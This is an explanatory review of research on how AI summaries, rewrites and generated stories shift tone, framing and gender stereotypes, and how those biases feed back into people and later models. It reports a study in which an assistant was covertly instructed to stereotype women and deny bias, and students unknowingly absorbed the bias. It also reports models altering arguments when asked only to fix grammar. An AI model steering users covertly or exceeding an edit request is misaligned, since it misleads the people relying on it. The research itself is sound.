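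## Do AI news summaries make the news more negative?

Millions of people can now get a summary of an article by pressing a button in their web browser, whereas few will ever read an article's hundredth retelling. In the largest test of these summaries, they were less negative, angry and fearful than the original articles. The test scored the wording of the texts, not which facts they kept, and a summary can keep the bad news while describing it calmly. The result therefore may not contradict what ChatGPT did with the flight story, even though it looks like the opposite. Smaller studies of interviews, reviews and essays often find that text becomes more neutral, but they measure different things and disagree about how much it changes.

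### Three browsers, 41,331 summaries

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US news outlets, including The New York Times, Reuters and Fox News, dated from January 2024 to June 2025. In February and March 2026, a program opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and used the browser's standard summary function. The researchers wrote no prompt, so the summaries are what an ordinary user would get. All three browsers returned a usable summary for 13,777 articles.

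They scored articles and summaries with the same tools. For negativity, they used a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) trained on more than 6 million Facebook posts by news outlets. A text counts as negative if it conveys an emotion such as sadness or disgust, insults or mocks someone, or is strongly critical. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. On a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, these labels matched a human annotator's 85% of the time for negativity, 80% for anger and 74% for fear. Two human annotators agreed about fear only 83% of the time.

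The table gives both directions of change, averaged over the three browsers. The last two rows multiply the numbers of articles by the percentages.

| | Negativity | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that expressed it | 6,759 | 8,198 | 10,693 |
| Share of these with a milder summary | 34.8% | 56.1% | 21.2% |
| Articles that didn't express it | 7,018 | 5,579 | 3,084 |
| Share of these whose summary added it | 8.8% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
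| Number of articles with a milder summary | about 2,350 | about 4,600 | about 2,270 |
| Number of articles whose summary added it | about 620 | about 130 | about 360 |

The percentages alone don't show whether the news as a whole became more or less fearful, because they apply to groups of different sizes. If only 200 out of 1,000 articles expressed fear, the summaries would, at the same rates, reduce fear in 42 articles and add it to 94. If every changed article counts equally, fear increases overall when there are more than about 1.8 fear-free articles for each fearful one (21.2 ÷ 11.7).

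In this sample, fearful articles outnumbered fear-free ones by about 3.5 to 1, so the summaries reduced fear in roughly six times as many articles as they added it to. But political news is unusually fearful. If the summaries added and reduced fear at the same rates in news where less than 36% of articles expressed fear, they would make that news more fearful overall, though nobody has shown that the rates would hold there.

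Counting changed articles also gives a drop from strong to moderate fear the same weight as a drop from moderate to none, and it leaves out any moderately fearful article whose summary was strongly fearful. The totals avoid both problems. About 78% of the articles expressed some fear, compared with 70% of the summaries, and strong fear fell from 14% to 9%. The share expressing anger fell from 60% to 31%, and the share with negative wording fell from 49% to 36%.

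The browsers differed most on anger, which Edge reduced in 73% of angry articles and Comet in 42%. For fear, Comet came closest to balance, reducing it in 17% of fearful articles and adding it to 14% of the others. Edge reduced fear in 27% of fearful articles and added it to 6% of the others.

For immigration news, the summaries added fear to 22% of fear-free articles and reduced it in 17% of fearful ones, but the difference between these rates wasn't statistically significant. Even if the rates are exact, fear would have increased overall only if more than 44% of the immigration articles were fear-free. In the whole sample, 22% of articles were fear-free, so fear in immigration news probably fell too.

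### Would any shorter text seem calmer?

Some of the drop may come from shortening. A summary that leaves out most quotations will probably omit an angry one near the end of a long article. Xia and colleagues found that longer articles were more likely to lose anger and fear, which fits this explanation, although length made no clear difference to negativity. The study shows that the browsers toned down their sources, but it had no human summaries for comparison, so a person writing at the same length might have removed just as much.

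Scoring errors are another problem. If the classifier mislabels about one text in seven, it will sometimes give an article and its summary different labels even when their tone is the same. Such errors probably explain some of the 8.8% of neutral articles that seemed to gain negativity. The totals are more reliable, because errors in opposite directions cancel out as long as the classifier is equally accurate on articles and summaries.

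### How a summary adds fear

To find out why some summaries became more negative, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did in all three browsers, and 159 neutral articles whose summaries were more negative in all three. The summaries had mostly condensed criticism and dropped its context. One MSNBC article discussed a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks", payments funded by promised cuts in government spending, in 20 paragraphs that included calculations and quotations from both sides. Its summaries opened by stating that the payments would almost certainly not happen. Another article gave a nuanced account of a contested Democratic primary, which its summaries described with words such as "flashpoint" and "conflict".

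Changing the order of events could have the same effect. One article began with the news that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries began with the fire breaking out.

The 70 articles are too many to be a coincidence. If each browser had added fear independently, at its own average rate, only about four articles would have gained it in all three. Shortening may be especially likely to make some articles frightening. GPT-5.2 may also have missed fear in some of the originals, which would make even faithful summaries seem to have added it.

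The researchers concluded that the added negativity came mainly from presenting real facts in a skewed way, not from making facts up. A story passed along a transmission chain can likewise become more negative through omissions alone.

### Interviews and product reviews

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) used four fairly small or old models to summarise 1,000 CNN and NPR interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. GPT-4o-mini classed every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. In a separate check on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time.

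The class changed in about 22% of cases overall. The table adds up the published figures by direction, so a review that went from positive to neutral counts as more negative. All percentages are shares of all summaries, so the two directions are directly comparable.

| Model | Interviews, more negative | Interviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative | Reviews, more positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
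| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.6% | 14.2% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.3% | 11.6% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | 12.0% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9.8% | 16.4% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

With every model, more interviews shifted towards positive than towards negative, which agrees with the browser study, though the margins are much smaller here. For reviews, three models shifted about as many in each direction, while Phi-3-mini turned many positive reviews neutral. In both kinds of text, shifts to neutral were more common than shifts away from it. A model that moves text towards neutral will make gloomy interviews less negative and enthusiastic reviews less positive, which may explain much of the difference between the interview and review results.

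The choice of facts can change the class, as it did for one customer's review of a tablet. The customer liked the apps and found the tablet light, attractive and sometimes very fast, but decided to return it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the apps, the poor storage, the connection problems, the battery drain and the return, but left out the speed and the looks. The class changed from neutral to negative. Whether this was a distortion is debatable, since the customer did send the tablet back.

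Asking models to preserve the sentiment and avoid bias didn't reliably help. With that instruction, Phi-3-mini changed the sentiment class of 25.5% of reviews, down from 34.5%, but Llama-3.2-3B's rate rose from 14.9% to 24%.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper with more models, found an overall rate of change of 26.4% and added a test of buying decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or model summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The paper calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes in framing, so the test shows that a large change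 can affect a decision but does not measure the effect of a typical summary.

### Compared with summaries by people

The browser study and the work on reviews compare summaries with their sources, while *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares models with people. Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles, and estimated how often they framed the news, meaning presented it through a particular interpretation. For example, a human summary reported that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products.

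Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert then labelled 320 of the summaries and agreed fairly well with the majority vote (Cohen's kappa was 0.62). The expert saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models called framed and in 16.3% of the rest. Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct the totals.

By this estimate, people framed about 31% of their summaries of health and science news and 53% of their summaries of political news. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed a higher share, particularly on politics. Small models often framed a lower share, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey an interpretation. Models given extra training on BBC summaries also framed the news less, so training can change how much they do it.

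The benchmark counts any framing, whether it makes the news sound more alarming, as in the meat example, or better, as when a summary calls a new drug a triumph. The results therefore don't contradict the browser study, since a summary can interpret the news more heavily than a person would and still be less angry than the article. The correction assumes that the three judges make the same errors on every system's output. They called longer summaries framed slightly more often, so differences in length could explain part of the gap between models and people.

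### Rewritten arguments

Studies of rewriting disagree more directly. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve short arguments and student essays. They examined one version of Llama 3.1 most closely, scoring sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Its rewriting lowered the score by more than 20% for 335 texts and raised it by more than 20% for 211. But most originals scored only slightly above zero, so a tiny change could exceed 20%. The average fell from 0.13 to 0.11, which Huber and Niklaus interpret as a move towards neutral. Short German arguments instead became much more positive.

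*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a different result for student essays about self-driving cars, which came from a collection that Huber and Niklaus also used. Model edits increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, while people's own edits usually changed each category of emotion by less than 5%. In one example, a model removed all mention of the drawbacks of self-driving cars.

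The two studies used different models, instructions and measures. If positive and negative language both increase, they can offset each other and leave a single score from negative to positive almost unchanged. "More neutral" can therefore mean either fewer emotional words or a more even mix of them. The large gap between model and human edits is some evidence that models change emotional wording more than people do, but it is little evidence of a negative bias, since positive language increased more.

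### Bad facts in mild words

A summariser chooses which facts to keep and what tone to describe them in, and these scores can mix up the two choices. For example, an article about the ferry line might report that furious passengers endured a nine-hour nightmare when a ramp broke, and that the line has also opened a café and cut its fares.

| Summary | Facts it keeps | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| "Passengers waited nine hours after a ramp broke." | Only the bad one | Neutral |
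| "Passengers endured a nightmare wait, but the line has opened a café and cut fares." | The bad one and both good ones | Partly negative |

The first summary has the stronger content bias but the milder tone. A scorer based on emotional language would probably rate it less negative than the second, while a coder who counts negative events would rate it more negative.

In the flight story, coders counted events and found that ChatGPT kept more of the bad ones. Xia and colleagues scored language instead, and several of their other results suggest that much of the change was in style. Of the articles with a personal tone, 73% received a more impersonal summary, and 78% of the most engaging articles received a duller one. Negative articles about crime were especially likely to get a neutral summary. Calmer wording probably explains most of that shift, since a summary of a murder trial can hardly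 omit the murder. Gemini likewise softened the emotion in most posts over long chains.

Headlines may also be more negative than summaries because news outlets use them to attract readers, and people click more on negative headlines. A browser summary doesn't need to attract clicks, since it appears after the reader has opened the page.

Models may still favor bad facts over good ones but now describe them mildly. Alternatively, newer models may have no such bias, and the early result may have come from the plot of the flight story, the prompt or the old version of ChatGPT. The articles that became more fearful when summarized give the first explanation some support, since their summaries kept the criticism and dropped the context. But the researchers selected those articles for that increase in fear, so they can't show what summaries usually keep. A political article may also be about a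 single scandal and, unlike the flight story, contain no good news for the model to drop.

Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by tracking facts and tone separately in the same summaries. To check accuracy, Xia and colleagues already had a model split each summary into sentences and compare these with the article. Researchers could reverse this check by splitting each article into statements and recording which ones reach the summary. People would rate whether each statement was good or bad news and how much the story depended on it. They would separately rate the tone of the wording for the statements that reached the summary.

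The first reading would be right if the summaries kept bad facts more often than equally important good ones, but in milder words, and the second if they kept both equally often. Having editors summarise the same articles at the same length would provide a human baseline. Running the flight story through the same three browsers would then help show whether any difference from the early ChatGPT result comes from newer models or from the kind of text.

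## Do models exaggerate gender stereotypes in what they write?

When ChatGPT shortened stories, it slightly favoured the stereotypical details. Shortening a story only involves keeping, dropping or rewording what is there, while writing a new one also involves choosing the characters. Results for new stories are mixed. Recent models often make women more common in a job than they really are, but they still rank jobs from feminine to masculine much as people do, and they describe women and men in different words. In their stories about talking animals, there are almost no female characters.

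Models exaggerate how completely one gender dominates a job, compared with labour statistics. The animal stories are the best evidence that models can be more skewed than human writers. Most studies of wording only compare a model's text about women with its text about men, so they can't show whether the two would differ less if people wrote them.

### Was the doctor late, or the nurse?

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) describes an early test that used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift", for example, "she" could be either person, and the model had to say who was late. The researchers wrote 15 of these sentences, each with one stereotypically male job and one stereotypically female job. They also swapped the jobs and the pronouns, so a model that always chose the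 first person mentioned would give the same answer for "he" as for "she".

In the test, four models from 2023 chose the stereotypically female job 6.8 times as often as the male one when the pronoun was "she". When it was "he", they chose the male job 3.4 times as often. They pointed out the ambiguity in only 5% of their first answers. But they could ignore the stereotype when names made the answer clear. When the sentence included "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse", they matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time.

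Kotek and colleagues compared these choices with US employment figures and with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine each job seems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For "he", the models' choices matched the ratings (0.67) more closely than the employment figures (0.50). For "she", the difference was small (0.49 for the ratings and 0.46 for the employment figures). The researchers concluded that the models amplified stereotypes about women, because with "she" the models chose stereotypically female jobs more often than either the ratings or the employment figures suggested. They found no similar effect for men.

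The evidence that models amplify stereotypes is weaker than it looks. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 45% of doctors are women, and that nurses and doctors are equally likely to be late. The chance that "she" is the nurse is then 0.90/(0.90 + 0.45), or about 67%. But as with the pictures of people cooking, a model that always picks the likelier answer will answer "nurse" every time. The models gave the same answer on all three attempts about 90% of the time, so picking the likelier answer could explain much of the excess. And because nobody tested people on the same sentences, the results can't show that the models relied on stereotypes more than people do.

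### More women, in much the same order

Newer models, by contrast, tend to write about women when they can invent the character. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about someone in a given job, including the main character's full name. They collected 75 openings from each model for each of 106 jobs and inferred the characters' gender from their names. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters. They made up at least 80% in 35 of the jobs, while men reached that share in only five. Every model wrote too few men compared with US labour statistics, by 14 to 29 percentage points on average.

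The order of the jobs changed much less. Suppose women are really 5% of carpenters, 45% of doctors and 90% of nurses, but 20%, 85% and 99% in a model's writing. Women's share of every job has risen, but carpentry is still the most masculine and nursing the most feminine. For all ten models, the order matched people's ratings of the jobs better than the labour statistics.

The models' rankings were consistently closer to the stereotype than to the facts, but only slightly. If we ignore ties, we can convert Kendall's tau into the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order. GPT-4o's ranking matched the human ratings on about 78% of pairs and the labour statistics on about 77%. The gap was widest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 73% and 67%. The ratings and the statistics are similar, so a ranking that matches one will largely match the other.

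Other studies also find more women, though not always by so much. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for biographies and personas (short profiles of invented people) in 63 jobs. On average, women outnumbered men and made up a larger share than they do in the real workforce. But the share of women hardly changed in manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of only about 2% between women and men across occupations, but imbalances more often favoured women.

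An average can also hide how uniform the characters within each job are. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write thousands of profiles for each of 41 US jobs. The profiles were far less mixed by gender than the real workforce. In the typical job, every profile from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium had the same gender, as did 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini 2.5.

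A model can exaggerate the separation of women and men across jobs without changing the total number of women. If one job is 60% women and another is 40% women, a model that writes everyone in the first as a woman and everyone in the second as a man is off by 40 percentage points in both, but its average across the two jobs is still correct at 50%.

The models usually exaggerated the real gender majority in a job, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model they reversed it, and in 20 of those they turned a mostly male job into a mostly female one. Women are 23% of chefs in the US, but all four models wrote most chefs as women. Gemini wrote 78% of engineers as women, when the true figure is 15%.

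The study is less clear about whether the models over-represent women overall. For a job with a typical share of women, it estimates that three of the models over-represent women by 7 to 11 points and that Gemini under-represents them by 8 points. But its estimate for all four models together is 6 points below the real share. The finding that profiles are too uniform is more secure because it doesn't depend on this estimate.

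This still compares the models' output with the workforce rather than with what people write. Each request asked for a single profile, and describing a typical nurse every time doesn't imply that all nurses are women. If 10,000 people each described one nurse, they might also describe very few men.

### The missing female animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, presented at the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked people and six models to continue almost the same story about a talking animal. They gave the models a line in which an animal says, "I must go to the river", and asked for up to three more sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and in other versions it went to a farm, a kitchen or a store. The prompt didn't mention children, but talking animals are common in children's books.

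The models wrote 23,800 stories. The animal was male in 9,673 of them and female in 513. In the rest, the model called it "it" or repeated a name such as "the bear". Only 8 of 3,400 bears and 19 of 3,400 dogs were female, and just over half of the female characters were cats.

The human data come from a survey of 1,327 people by The Pudding (2025), a data journalism outlet. Respondents continued the river version, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories. The last column of the table leaves out animals without a gender.

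| Who wrote the stories | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| All six models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| Olmo 3, all settings | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, all settings | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, all settings | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
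| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all settings | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1, all settings | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |

In the river stories, people wrote about three male animals for every female, and the models wrote about eleven. The models wrote fewer males than people did, but the number of females fell much further. The models therefore magnified a human bias by the strictest of the three baselines, since both groups continued the same line. Their ratio is also higher than the one in published fiction. In 300 popular children's books, male animals appear about twice as often as female ones, according to ScienceAlert.

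The survey is an imperfect baseline because its respondents were readers of The Pudding who chose to take part, and they may think about gender more than most people do. Unlike the models, they also read a short introduction about a study of "predictive tendencies". These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not a threefold difference in the female share.

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models to avoid gender when it is unclear, and argue that this neutrality erases female characters. Their figures suggest that neutrality is only part of the cause. If the models had removed gender from more stories, for males and females alike, about 8.7% of the river animals would still have been female, but only 2.8% were. The dogs in the river stories are even clearer evidence, because the models gave them a gender more often than people did, yet very few were female.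 Olmo 3, the most neutral model, came closest to the human balance of males and females when it did choose a gender.

Readers may assign a gender to a character even when the text doesn't. Publishers Weekly describes a 1987 study in which mothers reading aloud referred to animals of unstated gender as male 95% of the time. If parents still do this, they will often call a gender-neutral bear in an AI-written story "he".

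### What fine-tuning changed

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote mostly about women when asked for people with jobs, while Finkley and colleagues found that it wrote about almost no female animals when asked for animals. An overall preference for women or men can't explain both results.

Fine-tuning is a likely reason for the difference. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have corrected stories about doctors and flight attendants but not stories about bears. If they were right, fine-tuning reversed the pattern in the cases developers had in mind and left it unchanged elsewhere. The prompts could also explain some of the difference, because a character with a full name nearly always has an apparent gender, while a writer can call a bear "it".

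*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) used personality traits instead of jobs in its prompts, and 61% of the gender cues in the resulting stories were male. GPT-4o-mini had the largest male majority, at 65%, although most of its characters were women in the studies of jobs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the large number of women to fine-tuning because GPT-2 XL, an older model without it, made 82% of its main characters men. That comparison alone is weak evidence, since GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text. OLMo is better evidence that fine-tuning can reverse the gender imbalance, because it over-represented women in most jobs only after fine-tuning. But a reversal for one kind of character doesn't mean the model has lost the association between gender and work, because the jobs still rank in the same order by their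 share of women.

### Different words for women and men

Writing more female characters does little to reduce stereotyping if the model describes them all the same way. In the biographies that Mickel and colleagues collected, words about care, empathy and appearance were mainly associated with women, and different sports were associated with each gender. Words about family were more typical of men, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The researchers compared women and men within each job, so the differences don't arise merely because the models wrote more female nurses.

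OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies of women more often than the older GPT-3.5 but described women and men more differently. On average, the wording of its biographies was closer than GPT-3.5's to what each model wrote when the prompt specified a woman or a man. Women can therefore appear more often in a newer model's writing and also be more stereotyped.

The listener's gender matters as well as the character's. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models write short bedtime stories for a daughter or a son, with the storyteller and the family's country of origin held constant. It used published word lists to count words in more than 62,000 stories. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency (acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer about communion (caring and getting on with others) than stories for daughters. Words about being assertive were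 19% more common, and words about being sociable were 14% less common.

All 15 models that produced enough stories showed a difference in the same direction, though one model's estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference was small: at the reported rates, a 150-word story has about 5.2 agency words when written for a son and 4.8 when written for a daughter. Few parents would notice that in one story, but a child who hears a new one every night might get a noticeably different mix of words over a year.

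Descriptions of appearance seem to change more. *Biased Tales*, by Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, reports that references to the main character's appearance increased by 55% when the prompt specified a girl instead of a boy.

Both figures show that models reproduce a gender stereotype. But human authors also write differently about girls and boys, and neither figure has a comparable one for human-written stories, so they don't show whether a parent making up a story would stereotype more or less than a model.

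### Younger women on invented CVs

Age provides a firmer baseline because the real ages of working women and men can be measured. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025, *Nature*) reports that the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men across the workforce. The researchers also examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and women appeared younger than men on every site. They could check the real ages of celebrities, and the women pictured on the film database IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men.

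Text has the same association. In GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a social category such as "intern" or "chief of staff" was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older people. The correlation was 0.87 (1 would be perfect), and eight other language models showed the same pattern.

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether this affects what a model writes. In June 2024, they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for 54 jobs. The prompts differed only in the job and the applicant's name, and the researchers matched the female and male names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience.

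The second baseline was a further 2,700 CVs generated from prompts that gave no name or gender. Compared with these, the women were younger and less experienced, and the men were older and more experienced. When ChatGPT assigned the applicant's gender itself, the men were again older, by 1.3 years, so the result doesn't depend on the particular names.

ChatGPT also scored every CV from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. But young women scored higher than young men. Each year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or a little over one point across 30 years. This difference is small, but it could decide the order of applicants with nearly equal scores.

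The researchers say that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. It does relative to the census, because it adds an age gap that the workforce as a whole doesn't have. But the census comparison covers only age, so it can't show whether the gap in experience is also false. There is less reason to think that ChatGPT exaggerates the bias in its sources. Its age gap of 1.6 years is much smaller than the one on IMDb, though CVs and pictures of film stars are too different to compare directly.

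### Preferred for the job, but offered less

Models often favour women when they assess applicants instead of inventing them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. It also describes a test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. The CVs in such tests are the same for both genders, so the natural baseline is equal treatment, and these models depart from it in the opposite direction to the traditional stereotype.

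Models can favor women in hiring but offer them less pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models from around 2023 the same 120 CVs with different names or pronouns. Women were 14% more likely than men to get the job, and most models also rated them as better qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less money, and the overall gap was under 3 cents per dollar. The average gap between men and women working full-time in the US is 16 cents, but that average covers people in different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are fairer than employers.

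A larger experiment suggests a possible source of the pay gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made female and male versions of 2,484 CVs. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. The male versions had a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 3%. Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, the researchers had added stereotyped descriptions, so that a woman might be an "understanding" people manager and a man a "technical" lead.

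To separate the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the description, they gave 300 of the CVs the same description in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior recruiter. Masculine descriptions raised the estimate in every case. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

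The rest came from the descriptions, so stereotyped wording can lower a woman's estimated pay even if the model ignores her name. The models' written recommendations also described the women as warmer, but Keita and colleagues found that this mostly repeated the words they had added.

In the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, where models invented both the worker and the salary, three of the four models typically gave women and men in the same job identical pay. The real median gap in the jobs the researchers could compare was $7,592 a year in favour of men. Compared with labour statistics, these models therefore understate the pay gap, even though they exaggerate how far women and men work in separate jobs.

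## Do model biases pass back to people and to later models?

Suppose a model summarises the ferry article for a local website, mentioning the broken ramp but not the new café. A resident who reads the summary may start telling friends that the ferry is unreliable. A developer may later train a new model on the page and on whatever the resident has posted about the ferry. The bias would then have passed from people's writing to a model, and from that model back to people and to a later model.

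Researchers have tested parts of the loop in which model biases pass back to people and to later models. People who worked with a biased system became more biased, and a small language model usually became more gender-biased after training on its own output. But repeated generation can also weaken a bias, and AI-written text on the web is more cheerful than other web text. Nobody appears to have traced a preference for bad news, threats or impossible ideas through the whole loop.

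### Learning to see sad faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closest to building the loop. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

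The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On new sets, again evenly divided, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time. People who studied earlier participants' answers before judging new sets answered "more sad" 55% of the time. The network therefore magnified the bias in the answers it had learned from, and was more biased than these people.

Much of this came from noise in the answers, since the first participants were right only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers, switching just enough of them to make 53% "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When the answers were random except for the same 3-point bias, the network called every set "more sad", as would any system that always picks the more likely answer.

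A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets and saw the network's answer after each judgement. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network and 56.3% of the time while working with it, rising to 61.4% in the last 50 sets. People made these judgements before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they weren't simply copying it.

Other groups saw people's answers instead, or saw answers with a false label.

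| Whose answers participants saw | Label on the answers | Rise in "more sad" judgements | How often participants gave way when the answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| The network's | Human | 3.9 points | 17% |
| Other people's | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| Other people's | Human | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

The network's answers influenced participants more than other people's answers did, and any answer had more influence when participants believed it came from an AI. This suggests that people may pick up a bias more readily from a model than from another person.

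A further experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a White man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

In the face experiment, people interpreted something unclear, so it resembles retellers turning ambiguous events into bad ones more than it resembles them dropping good events. Participants also saw the network's answer 300 times in a row, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the new participants' answers. That network would have started from a larger bias than the first.

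### Career advice from a biased assistant

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested whether a language model's gender bias ends up in what people write. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional recent graduate. Each student read one of four biographies, with either a man's or a woman's name and pronouns. Some students worked without AI, and the rest had to consult Llama 3.3 at least three times.

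For some of these students, hidden instructions told the model to treat men as natural leaders and women as naturally supportive, to recommend jobs to match, and to deny any bias. For the others, the instructions told it to avoid stereotypes. A classifier then labelled every sentence as about agency or communion, the two qualities measured in the study of bedtime stories. The researchers also recorded whether more than 60% of US workers in the recommended job share the graduate's gender.

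| Who wrote the plan | Agency sentences, male graduate | Agency sentences, female graduate | Job matched the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Students with the model told to avoid stereotypes | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Students with the model told to follow stereotypes | 72% | 48% | 71% |
| The model told to follow stereotypes, on its own | 63% | 29% | 74% |

The biased assistant doubled the gap in agency, from 12 points to 24. Nearly all of the change was in the plans for women, since those for men did not differ significantly between the groups. None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions.

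The students could use the model's wording, so the results don't show that their opinions changed, whereas people's own judgements did shift in the face experiment. In the student study, the bias came from an explicit instruction, and the "neutral" model was instructed not to stereotype. No group used an assistant without instructions about gender, so the study doesn't measure how much bias an ordinary assistant would pass on.

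Earlier results are mixed. According to Hossain and colleagues, Baumler and Daumé (2026) found that biased word suggestions made co-written stories more stereotyped. Wambsganss and others (2023) found no transfer of bias when students wrote peer reviews in German, but the assistant the students used had shown no measurable bias itself.

### When the model writes most of the essay

A model can change what people write even when it isn't instructed to favour one side. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who let the model write much of the essay were 69% more likely to give a neutral answer than those without access. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI.

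The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong view may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, which would make heavy use look more neutralising than it is.

The paper's editing experiment avoids this problem, because people and models revised the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions. The models made larger changes that tended to move every essay in the same direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could alter the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the model's version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, although it still concludes that America isn't ready.

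Similar changes may be affecting decisions. A detection tool classified 21% of the peer reviews for a large 2026 machine-learning conference as AI-written. These reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. If reviewers learn what is normal from such reviews, they may become more generous, the reverse of a negativity bias.

### How rare content disappears

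Later models can pick up a bias directly by training on text that earlier models wrote. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of AI-detection tools. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages that automated programs can collect contained AI-written or AI-edited text, and that this share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The share was lowest, at about 12%, on the sites that other important sites link to most. Developers choose which pages to train on, so the share in a model's training text may be quite different.

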